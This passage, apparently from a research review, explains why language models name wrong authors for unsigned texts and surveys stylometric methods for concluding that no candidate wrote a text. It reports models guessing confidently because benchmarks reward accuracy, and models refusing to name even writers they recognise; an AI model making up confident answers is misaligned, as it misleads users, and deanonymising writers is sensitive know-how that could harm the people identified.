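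This includes the 4% guess in the famous essayist example. Over 100 such essays, a model that always names the essayist will score about 4, even though about 96 of its answers are wrong, while a model that always says it doesn't know will score 0.

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for guessing is then

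p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Declining still scores 0, so guessing is better only if this amount is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a 4% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
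|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.60 | −1.00 |

Naming the essayist is better than saying "I don't know" only if the penalty for a wrong name is less than 1/24 of the reward for a right one. If the model's failure to recognize the text has already lowered the probability that the essayist wrote it to 0.4%, the penalty must be less than about 1/250 of the reward. A penalty that small might suit a party game, but it would be far too low for someone trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint.

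### Facts that appear only once

Scoring affects the later stages of a model's development. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), an earlier paper, explains why a base model would already make things up, even if its training text contained no errors. It deals with arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

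Suppose the training text states 1,000 such facts, and 200 of them appear only once. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate then predicts that about 20% of the facts people state next will be new. A calibrated base model, whose probabilities match how often things occur in real text, must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for facts it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones. So nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In simplified form:

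hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with simple models that predict each item only from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of training records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records could stay below the share seen once because miscalibration also rose. The researchers also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could cut hallucination by up to 40%, because the models then assigned more probability to facts they had seen.

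The byline of an obscure essay seems to be one of these arbitrary facts. If Harrow's canal essay appeared online once, under Harrow's name, nothing else in the training text would connect the two. But authorship is not always arbitrary. Writers have habits that a model can learn, as when Fable 5.2 recognised Joyce Carol Oates's new story. The result sets no minimum error rate for facts that follow a learnable pattern, so it applies much better to writers who almost never appear in the training text than to well-known ones.

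The theory also doesn't predict that the name will be famous. Its 2025 version assumes that every possible answer to an unseen question is equally likely to be right, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of authors, since some people write far more than others. The theory can explain why a base model makes up an author, but explaining why that author is George Orwell requires a popularity prior or a similarity in style.

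Kalai and Vempala doubted that their result covers references to books and articles. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes, so a model should see the reference more than once. They concluded that models have no statistical reason to invent references, but may do so for other reasons, such as limited capacity. Some other cause must exist, because the models that Zhong and colleagues tested often gave wrong authors for real papers. One candidate is a failure that Calderon and colleagues measured, in which models do not recall facts they have stored.

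In *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, OpenAI says that hallucination isn't inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. The company is replying to people who have read this work as proof that it is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of real text, but a chat model doesn't have to predict real text well.

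### Do models guess less when guessing costs more?

Nobody disputes the arithmetic of the scoring argument, but it is unclear whether the argument describes how companies train their models. A survey of ten public benchmarks can't settle this, because companies choose their own training rewards and rarely publish them. OpenAI's stated policy ranks a wrong answer below no answer, which most benchmarks don't do.

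Benchmarks could still influence which models and methods a company keeps. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred o4-mini. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so developers can resist the pressure to guess.

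Experiments on small models show that rewards can change how often a model guesses. Kang and colleagues' models learned to guess or to decline on unfamiliar questions, depending on whether they lost points for declining. The small open model Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer, even when it was wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that the model declined 55% of the questions in one trivia test after training that rewarded admitting uncertainty as much as answering correctly.

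Larger models decline more often when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how much credit they would get for declining. The amounts were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. All four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but still not often enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where every model scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

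Scoring may not be the whole problem, because a model also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. If it puts that chance at 60% when it is really 4%, it will still name a famous essayist even when a wrong name loses a full point. Permission to decline may not be enough either. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

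### What happens inside the model

Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's small Gemma 2 models for what makes them answer or decline. They found some features (patterns of internal activity) that responded to names the model had information about, and others that responded to unfamiliar names. By artificially strengthening these features, they could make a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer, or invent details about something it had no information on.

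Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for a known name suppress them. This suppression can lead to a wrong answer when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

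That error resembles a false attribution, except that the question already contained the famous name. An unsigned essay contains no author's name for the model to recognise. If the same mechanism causes false attributions, something else must suppress the default reply that the model does not know, perhaps a familiar subject or a famous name the model generated while reasoning. Neither study tested this.

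Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the two tendencies directly in ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used questions from three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a text that lacks the needed information.

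Nguyen and colleagues took the models' highest score among first tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among those that begin a reply such as "Don't know". A positive difference predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the difference matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

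To find the parts responsible, the researchers put a gate on each component of a model. They tuned the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, adding pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. Components promote answering if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and promote abstaining if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. A median of 5% of components fell into one of these two groups.

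The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the model, and those that promote abstaining mostly act in the last fifth of its layers. By then, the push towards an answer is often too strong for them to reverse. Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (from about 30% to 20%) but decline more answerable ones (from 32% to 42%). Even after a thousandfold increase, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. But strengthening the answering components tenfold almost stopped the models from declining answerable questions.

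Removing the answering components also made models answer more often. If answering and abstaining were simply two opposing forces, we would expect the models to abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues found that models were worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones without these components, so the components do more than push towards an answer.

The circuit also contains information that the models' replies don't use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. The classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and it wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32% for the margins.

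None of the benchmarks involved naming the author of a text. The study also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, and "who wrote the canal essay?" has an answer, even if no model has learned it. A similar competition between answering and abstaining could explain why a model names Orwell, but someone would have to repeat the measurements on unsigned texts to find out.

### The same model with two prompts

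The most direct evidence about authorship comes from a test in which Desai and colleagues changed the prompt. They gave 500 of the journal reviews and 500 of the Reddit comments to Fable 5.2. In the simple prompt, they asked "Who wrote this text? Name the author as precisely as you can" for reviews and requested the exact username for comments. In the prompt for their main results, they asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure.

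They also accessed the model through both the programming interface (API) and Claude Code. In Claude Code, they replaced the standard instructions with their own, turned off all tools and removed the account holder's email address. Each row of the table covers 500 replies. Safety filters blocked most of the few replies missing from the last three columns.

| Texts | Prompt | Access | Right name | Any name | Refused | Could not tell |
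|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | simple | API | 128 | 294 | 22 | 168 |
| Reviews | best answer | API | 134 | 442 | 14 | 28 |
| Reviews | simple | Claude Code | 47 | 64 | 205 | 218 |
| Reviews | best answer | Claude Code | 97 | 184 | 268 | 32 |
| Reddit | simple | API | 157 | 296 | 77 | 126 |
| Reddit | best answer | API | 181 | 480 | 16 | 2 |
| Reddit | simple | Claude Code | 22 | 34 | 443 | 23 |
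| Reddit | best answer | Claude Code | 145 | 291 | 199 | 9 |

A current model doesn't always give a name, even when the prompt asks for one. With the simple prompt through the API, Fable 5.2 named nobody for about 40% of the texts. In most of these replies, it said that it could not identify the writer. The replies without a name were concentrated among writers with low familiarity ratings, for whom declining to name someone makes the most sense.

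Asking for a best answer removed most of these abstentions but added few right answers. On reviews, it produced 148 more names but only 6 more correct ones. On Reddit, it produced 184 more names and 24 more correct ones. If a right name scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the best-answer prompt scores higher than the simple prompt on both sets. If a wrong name instead scores −1, the best-answer prompt scores lower on both, with −174 against −38 on reviews and −118 against +18 on Reddit.

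The simple prompt did not prevent wrong names either. Fable 5.2 was wrong in 166 of the 294 cases where it named a reviewer and 139 of the 296 where it named a Reddit user. This may be partly because the prompt also included an instruction to name the author and ended with a line for the name. The share of wrong names would probably be higher for typical writers, because the writers in both samples were more familiar than those in the full collections.

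We can't credit the whole difference to the words "best answer", because that prompt also made the model list its observations, quote evidence and explain its reasoning before it gave a name. The extra reasoning may have helped it recall some of the additional correct names, and may also have produced candidates that the model was then less likely to withhold. A cleaner test would add or remove only the sentence about being unsure.

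Many of the reviews were AI-written, which also complicates the results. About half of the review replies that named nobody said AI had written or helped write the text, and Pangram also detected AI writing in 93% of those cases. Asking for the human author of such a text invites a wrong name, however well the model knows human reviewers. Among the Reddit replies that named nobody, only about 1% mentioned AI, so the Reddit results are better evidence of how the prompt affects guessing.

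### Refusing is different from not knowing

Accessing the model through Claude Code changed the results even more than the prompt did. With the simple prompt, refusals rose from 22 to 205 on reviews and from 77 to 443 on Reddit. The most common stated reason was that a wrong name could harm somebody, which appeared in 422 of the 443 Reddit refusals.

This behaviour only partly fits a model that penalises errors heavily, as recommended in the scoring argument, because such a model would still name the writers it recognises with confidence. Fable 5.2 usually gives the correct name for users who are very familiar to it, and the Reddit sample included 72 comments by such users. Yet with the simple prompt in Claude Code, it gave only 34 names across the whole sample, of which 22 were correct and 12 were wrong. It therefore withheld many names it could have given correctly. Desai and colleagues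 also found that many refusals concerned familiar writers.

A refusal of this kind differs from abstention, and anyone who counts both as "no name" could conclude that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge well when it is mostly refusing the task. Desai and colleagues do not explain why the route made such a difference, and they ran this comparison only on Fable 5.2. Chat app users may see a different mix of names, refusals and abstentions from the one researchers measure through the API.

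## How does stylometry conclude that none of the candidates wrote a text?

Scholars have also credited a famous writer with the work of a less famous one. "A Funeral Elegy" is a poem of just over four thousand words in memory of William Peter, published in 1612 under the initials "W. S." In a 1989 book, the American scholar Donald Foster cautiously suggested that Shakespeare wrote it. By 1996 he was sure, and several North American editions of Shakespeare's collected works included the poem. He withdrew the claim in 2002. In *An elegy to the error*, Foster accepted that the poem looked like the work of the less famous playwright John Ford, though he thought there was too little evidence to be certain.

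By his own account, Foster had considered every known W. S. and every published writer of memorial verse from 1570 to 1630, including Ford. He noticed that Ford's work resembled the elegy, but thought Ford was imitating its author. He also did not believe that Ford, who knew the Peter family, would have deceived them with false initials.

According to *Don Foster and the Funeral Elegy* (Kathman, 2002), Foster's detailed comparison was much narrower, covering every poem by someone with the initials W. S. and every funeral elegy written in England between 1610 and 1613. This left out Ford, who had the wrong initials and whose known funeral poems date from 1606, 1616, 1625 and 1638. Foster's 1996 database of rare words also contained too little of Ford's work. After enlarging it, Foster found that the elegy's vocabulary overlapped more with Ford's than with Shakespeare's.

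Foster's tests could still have ruled out Shakespeare without considering Ford. For each of 17 features, Foster worked out the range he would expect in a late poem by Shakespeare and checked whether the elegy fell inside it. The elegy passed all 17 tests, and none of 40 other poems from 1610 to 1613 came close. But Craig (2002), in *Common-words frequencies, Shakespeare's style, and the Elegy by W. S*, recalculated the ranges from Foster's figures and found that the elegy would have failed three of the tests if Foster had used the same kind of range for them as for the others. Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza had already pointed out in *Glass Slippers and Seven-League Boots* (1997) that Foster appears to have used only tests that the elegy passed, in which case they couldn't have ruled Shakespeare out.

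### Rejecting one author at a time

Elliott and Valenza used the same kind of test to rule authors out. In 1987, they and their students set out to shorten the list of people who supposedly wrote Shakespeare's works. They measured the range of many features in the plays and poems most securely attributed to Shakespeare, and rejected any text that fell outside too many of these ranges. Elliott and Valenza (2002) report in *So Much Hardball, So Little of It over the Plate* that none of the 37 claimants they could test matched Shakespeare. "A Funeral Elegy" didn't match either. They published their result for the poem five years before Foster changed his mind, so they didn't need to know who wrote it to reject Shakespeare.

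Their tests accepted all of the core Shakespeare works and rejected all of the claimants' works. The acceptances are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ranges came from those same core works. The tests also rejected *Titus Andronicus* and the third part of *Henry VI*, which Elliott and Valenza took as a sign that Shakespeare had a co-author. They may be right, but if every rejection of a Shakespeare play counts as evidence of another author, it is hard to tell when a test is too strict.

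A method can easily be too strict and reject the true author. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, compared Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* with his other works and with works by Herman Melville and James Fenimore Cooper. Using only 250 common words, a classifier could distinguish the novel from each man's works with more than 98% accuracy. Treating that accuracy as proof of different authorship would wrongly rule out Hawthorne along with the other two. The classifier separated the novel from his other works by relying on a few differences, such as more uses of "she" in this novel and more of "he" in *The Scarlet Letter*.

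Koppel and colleagues avoid this mistake with a technique called unmasking. They remove the words that best distinguish the two books, train the classifier again, and repeat. The classifier's accuracy drops sharply after a few rounds if one person wrote both books, because only a few words differed much, and declines slowly if two people wrote them. In earlier tests in several genres and languages, using the shape of this decline to tell whether two books had the same author was more than 90% accurate. Unmasking doesn't work on short texts.

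The result for the elegy also depended on which words were counted. Craig tested it without proposing another author, by comparing 194 common words in 106 poems and plays. Based on the first 80 of these words, the elegy resembled Shakespeare's work about as much as his own poems did. With 140 or more, it looked like elegies by other people. This was not decisive, because poems by Thomas Nashe and George Herbert also resembled Shakespeare's work as much as his own poems did. But a match that disappears when more words are counted is weak evidence of authorship.

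### Voting with random sets of features

In *Authorship attribution in the wild*, Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2011) wanted a method for cases with thousands of candidates, where the true author might be missing. They repeatedly compared the text with the candidates' writing, using a different random set of features each time. If the same person did not come out as the closest match often enough, the program withheld a name.

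In the version they described in 2013, they took 2,000 words of known writing and a separate 500-word passage from each of 10,000 blogs. They measured how often each of 100,000 different strings of up to four characters appeared in each text. When the program simply chose the blogger whose known writing was most similar to a passage, it was right for 46% of 1,000 passages and gave a wrong name for the rest.

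They then ran 100 trials per passage, each using a random 40% of the features. The program named a blogger only if that person was the best match in more than 90 trials, and otherwise output "don't know". Someone who didn't write the passage might be the best match on a few sets of features, but is unlikely to be on nearly all of them.

With 1,000 candidates, this gave a precision of 93.2% (the share of the names given that are right) and a recall of 39.3% (the share of all passages that the program attributes correctly). For every 1,000 passages, the program would give about 393 right names and 29 wrong ones, and return "don't know" for the other 578.

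A program may answer "don't know" because it can't choose between two good candidates or because all the candidates are a poor match. Only the second is a reason to think that the author is missing. Wang lists two separate ways to handle missing authors. One is to train a program to answer "none of the alternatives", and the other is to let it abstain when its confidence is low.

Voting is also risky when there are few candidates, because one of them has to win each trial. Suppose a fourth person wrote the canal essay, in a style slightly closer to Quint's than to Harrow's or Pell's. Quint could easily win 92 of the 100 trials, and the program would name Quint.

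### Adding impostors

The impostors method solves this by adding competitors. An impostor is an author known not to have written the text. Koppel and Yaron Winter presented the method in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (2014). To test whether Quint wrote the canal essay, we would do the following:

1. Search a large collection for the 250 texts most similar to a sample of Quint's known writing, and pick 25 of them at random as impostors.
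2. Choose a random set of features and find which of the 26 texts (Quint's and the 25 impostors) is most similar to the canal essay.
3. Repeat this 100 times with different random features, and count how often Quint's text wins.
4. Conclude that Quint wrote the essay only if the count reaches a threshold.

These numbers come from the version Koppel and colleagues described in 2013, which used a threshold of 11 trials, chosen using separate data. That is much lower than the 90 they required for voting, but if all 26 texts were equally similar to the essay, each would win only about four trials. The table shows invented results for the canal essay.

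| Candidate | Trials won when the three compete | Trials won against 25 impostors | Did this person write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 5 | 4 | no |
| Pell | 3 | 2 | no |
| Quint | 92 | 8 | no |

Quint easily beats the other two candidates but does little better than chance against the impostors. Voting would therefore attribute the essay to Quint, while the impostors method rejects all three candidates. With a threshold of 6, the impostors method would also attribute it to Quint. If Quint did write the essay but won only 8 trials because it was short, a threshold of 11 would wrongly reject Quint.

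Koppel and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 pairs of 500-word blog posts. In half of the pairs, the same person had written both posts. The method classified 87.3% of the pairs correctly. Koppel's team still called it somewhat speculative in 2013, but it has since become standard. The free stylometry program stylo includes a version, which scholars have used to study Julius Caesar's disputed writings. The Computational Stylistics Group's *Authorship verification with the package ‘stylo’* quotes the team's explanation that two texts by the same person must be significantly more similar to each other than to other people's texts, across many sets of features. Each trial can use any measure of similarity, including Burrows' Delta.

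A verification method that works well for one candidate can fail for a long list. If it has a 10% chance of wrongly matching each candidate who didn't write the text, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly match at least one of three such candidates 27% of the time, and at least one of 50 more than 99% of the time. A longer list therefore needs a stricter threshold.

### Verifying only the best candidate

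Ariel Stolerman and colleagues reduced the number of tests with a method called Classify-Verify. A closed-set classifier first picks the best candidate. A verification method then tests only that candidate, and the program returns no name if the candidate fails. For the canal essay, the classifier would pick Quint, and the impostors method could then reject Quint without anyone needing to test Harrow or Pell.

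The program tests only the top-ranked candidate, so if Harrow wrote the essay but Quint ranked first, it would never test Harrow and could at best name nobody. The top-ranked candidate is also more likely to pass by accident than one picked at random, because their writing is the closest match to the essay. A threshold that worked for random pairs of texts may therefore be too lenient here.

Long texts allow a simpler approach. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *More than Word Frequencies*, divide the questioned text into pieces and attribute each piece separately. If the author is on the list, most pieces should go to that person. If the author is missing, the pieces should be spread more evenly. With k candidates, and a share p of the pieces going to one of them, Chen and colleagues define the confidence in that candidate as

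f = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The value of f is 0 if the candidate gets only the share expected by chance and 1 if the candidate gets every piece. Suppose we cut the canal essay into 20 pieces. If Quint gets 9 of them, p is 0.45 and f is about 0.18. If Quint gets 17, f is about 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5, we would name Quint only in the second case.

This assumes that a missing author's pieces won't all resemble the same candidate, but they may well if the missing author is a relative, pupil or close colleague of someone on the list.

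### The cost of a strict threshold

*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) describes three kinds of error that an open-set method can make. In a false acceptance, the method attributes a text to someone on the list when its real author is not on it. In a false rejection, the author is on the list but the method names nobody. In a misidentification, the author is on the list but the method names someone else on it. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances and misidentifications but increases false rejections.

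In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues measured the benefit of declining to answer, using blogs by 100,000 authors. When their program always gave a name, it was right slightly more than 20% of the time. When it could decline, more than 80% of the names it gave were right, but it correctly identified the author of only half as many texts. For every 100 texts, it went from about 20 right names and 80 wrong ones to about 10 right and two or three wrong.

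Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, studied a case in which most of the possible authors were obscure. Victorian magazines published nearly 90% of their articles anonymously or under pseudonyms, and lesser-known people wrote more than half of them. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 36 prominent novelists to distinguish that person's novels from everyone else's, using the 1,000 most common words. If no classifier matched a text to its novelist, the program labelled the author unknown. If several did, it chose the match with the highest confidence.

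They first tested the program on 100-sentence pieces of novels. It correctly rejected 294 (81%) of the 365 pieces by novelists who weren't among the 36. It also wrongly rejected 569 (about 6%) of the 8,949 pieces by the novelists it had learned. Two thirds of all its rejections were wrong, because so few of the pieces were by unknown authors. If half the pieces had been, the same error rates would have made about 93% of the rejections right. So how far we can trust "none of these" depends on how likely it already was that the author wasn't among the candidates.

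The program did worst on authors with little known writing. It had only two of Charlotte Brontë's novels to learn from, and it rejected half of her test pieces. It also attributed to her 16 pieces by authors who were not candidates, all of them from *Wuthering Heights*, by her sister Emily. When Badirli and colleagues increased the vocabulary to 2,000 words, false rejections across all authors fell from 569 to 368, but the program attributed 18 pieces of Emily's novel to Charlotte.

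The second test used 27 magazine essays from 1837 and 1838. Scholars had already identified each essay's author from other evidence. Six of the essays were by novelists whose styles the program had learned, and 21 were by other people.

| Who wrote the essays | Number | Right name | Wrong name | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Dickens | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Three other novelists the program had learned | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
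| Writers the program had not learned | 21 | 0 | 3 | 18 |

Without the option of rejecting every candidate, the program would have attributed all three Dickens essays correctly, but it would also have attributed all 21 essays by lesser-known writers to prominent novelists. Avoiding 18 of those false attributions seems worth missing two essays by Dickens. A scholar looking for lost work by Dickens might still prefer a looser threshold and then check each result by hand.

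One of the three wrong names reflects a real resemblance between two writers. The program attributed Edward Howard's "The Marine Ghost" to Frederick Marryat. Howard had served under Marryat in the navy and later worked for him as an editor. Badirli and colleagues suggest that Marryat strongly influenced Howard's writing.

### How to score an unanswered question

To compare methods that abstain, researchers need a score that takes unanswered questions into account. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in analysing texts for authorship and plagiarism, has used one called c@1 for authorship verification:

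c@1 = (1/n) × (n_c + n_u × n_c/n)

Here n is the number of questions, n_c the number of right answers and n_u the number left unanswered. Each unanswered question earns partial credit equal to the share of all questions that the program got right. The score is the same as if the program had answered those questions too and got that share of them right. The table shows four invented programs, each given 100 questions.

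| Program | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 65 | 10 | 25 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Program B gets 65 points for its right answers and 25 × 0.65, or 16.25, for its unanswered questions, for a total of 81.25 out of 100. It scores higher than program A despite giving fewer right answers. Program C gets nothing, so a program can't win by leaving every question blank.

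That rule makes sense for verification, where guessing gets about half the answers right. It would work badly for naming who wrote a text when the program has never encountered the writer. A program that sensibly abstained on every such text would score 0, the same as one that gave 100 wrong names. The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose would give the abstaining program a higher score.

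The score also treats "don't know" differently from "none of these". If the true author is missing from the list, "none of these" is correct and should count in n_c, while "don't know" leaves the question unanswered.

### Giving "someone else" a probability

Erlygin and Zaytsev's system turns each text into a vector, which is a point on a sphere with many dimensions. A known author's texts cluster around one point. To fill in the "someone else" term in Bayes' rule, Erlygin and Zaytsev assume that texts by unknown authors are spread evenly over the sphere.

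Let β be the prior probability that the author is missing, and let K candidates share the rest equally. For candidate c, let r_c be how many times denser that person's texts are at the questioned text's position than they would be if spread evenly. In simplified form, the probability that someone else wrote the text is then

P(someone else | text) = β / (β + (1 − β) × (average of r_c over the K candidates))

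Suppose β is 0.5 for the canal essay, and r is 2 for Quint and 0.5 each for Harrow and Pell. The average r is 1, so the probability of "someone else" is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. Quint gets 33%, and Harrow and Pell get about 8% each. In a closed-set calculation, Quint would get 67%.

The assumption that unknown authors' styles are evenly spread is convenient but doubtful. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues found that writers with an average style match everybody fairly well. If many unknown writers have an average style, the assumption underestimates their number, and the calculation would give too much probability to any candidate who writes that way.

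Erlygin and Zaytsev use the system to predict which of its decisions are wrong, so a person can check them. They combine two warning signs: that a text lies near a boundary, either between two authors or between the known authors and everyone else, and that the text itself is hard to place, perhaps because the author was writing on an unusual topic.

They tested this on data from PAN's 2020 competition, with 100 known authors, three known documents for each, and another 100 authors who were not on the list. Their measure is 1 for a method that always flags the wrong decisions first and 0 for one that flags decisions at random. The table compares their combined method with the simplest alternative, which flags texts whose similarity score is close to the threshold.

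| Share of missing authors' texts wrongly accepted | Distance from threshold | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The combined method helped most at the strictest threshold, where flagging decisions by their distance from the threshold did slightly worse than flagging at random. But even its best result in the table was only a little over halfway from random to perfect, so a user who checked only the flagged decisions would still miss many errors.

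Leo and Kalita (2019), in *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning*, grouped the texts that their program had rejected, treated the largest groups as new authors and trained the program again. In one test with five known Victorian authors and three new ones, accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. Grouping rejected texts in this way could show that one unidentified person wrote several of them.

### When "none of these" is unreliable

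Short texts are the most common problem. In a closed-set test by Badirli and colleagues, their method scored 0.98 out of 1 on pieces of 100 sentences but only 0.48 on pieces of 10. In the open-set test with a 2,000-word vocabulary, it correctly attributed all 131 whole novels by writers in its training data and rejected all 12 by other writers.

A range measured on long texts can also be too narrow for short ones, because word rates vary more in short texts. Elliott and Valenza therefore used 51 tests for 20,000-word sections of plays, but only 14 for 3,000-word sections of poems. They complain that Foster applied the tests for plays to short poems, which led to "not Shakespeare" results even for *Venus and Adonis* and the *Sonnets*.

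A change of genre can look like a change of author. Shakespeare's undisputed poems include no long elegy to compare with the one for William Peter, and they are several years older. Most of his known writing is for the stage, where characters often tell each other to "come". In Craig's comparison, the low rate of that word in "A Funeral Elegy" was typical of poems in general, so it was weak evidence about who wrote this one. Similarly, methods that identify bloggers from their other blog posts become much less accurate when the questioned text is a tweet.

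Badly chosen impostors can make the test accept the wrong candidate or reject the right one. If we tested Harrow, Pell and Quint against 25 legal reports, all three might pass just because they write essays. If the impostors for Charlotte Brontë included Emily, Charlotte might fail on her own work. Choosing impostors whose writing resembles the candidate's helps prevent false matches but can cause more false rejections.

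## How could a language model honestly say that the author is unknown?

A stylometric program can reject Harrow, Pell and Quint because somebody has given it signed work by all three and a threshold to apply. A chat model usually has only the passage and the name it generates. To honestly say that the author is unknown, it needs a signal that is strong when the name is right and weak when the name is a fallback.

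### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest signal is stated confidence, the probability a model gives that its own answer is right. Desai and colleagues asked for this as a number between 0 and 1 with every name. Across all their public texts (stories, papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments), Fable 5.2 was right on 27%. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for only a quarter of the texts, but 87% of those answers were right.

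Suppose we accept a name only at 25% confidence or more and treat every other answer as "unknown". For every 100 texts, Fable 5.2 would then give about 22 right names and 3 wrong ones. Without the threshold, it gave 27 right answers and 73 wrong ones, a few of which called the author anonymous. The table applies the same threshold to five models.

| Model | Texts still answered | Share of those right | Right names kept | Wrong answers before, per 100 texts | Wrong answers after, per 100 texts |
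|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% | 80% | 73 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% | 82% | 83 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 52% | 77% | 89 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 53% | 95% | 85 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 7% | 99% | 95 | 67 |

The threshold hardly helps with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose stated confidence averaged 43% although it was right 5% of the time. The Claude models were underconfident. Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17%, and it was right more often than that. Its confidence was only 27% when it correctly named Caspar Kaiser as the author of a signed review for *Nature Sustainability*. Because none of these models is well calibrated, a developer would have to choose a threshold for each one separately, using texts whose authors are known.

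The right threshold also depends on the penalty for a wrong name. If the penalty is nine times the reward for a right name, Fable 5.2 would score below zero with the 25% threshold and would do better by never answering. A higher threshold could fix this, since only 0.3% of all its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more.

The 87% figure would probably be lower for texts by obscure writers. In this collection, the threshold let through about 80% of Fable 5.2's right answers and 4.6% of its wrong ones. If both rates stayed the same in a collection where the model guessed right for only one text in 100, it would give 0.8 right names and 4.5 wrong ones per 100 texts, so only about 15% of its names would be right. The true figure could be higher, because the model may state less confidence when it reads an unfamiliar writer's work. Separate figures for stated confidence on familiar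 and unfamiliar writers would settle this, but Desai and colleagues do not report them.

### Asking more than once

We can also ask the same question several times and see whether the name changes. In the five-run test on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same answer every time for 404 of 1,240 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. In a single run, it was right on about 30% of the comments. Accepting only unanimous answers would keep at least 80% of the right names and reduce wrong answers from about 70% of the comments to 8%.

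This method seems to work slightly worse than the confidence threshold, and it takes five times as much computation as asking once. But the two results come from different collections of texts. Nobody appears to have compared the two signals on the same texts, or checked whether using both works better than using either alone.

Comparing answers across repeated runs can expose guesses that vary, but it works least well when a model gives the same wrong famous name every time. GPT-6.1 Sol, which named OpenAI for 71% of AI-written texts, would probably repeat many of those mistakes on every run. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) similarly note that consistent errors on factual questions can escape methods that look for disagreement. Comparing runs also tells us little at a temperature of 0, where the answers should barely differ.

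### Why knowing the guessed person proves little

Familiarity ratings predicted very well which writers a model could identify, so they might also serve as a check on its answers. After the model names someone, we could ask it to rate its familiarity with that person and discard the name if the rating is low.

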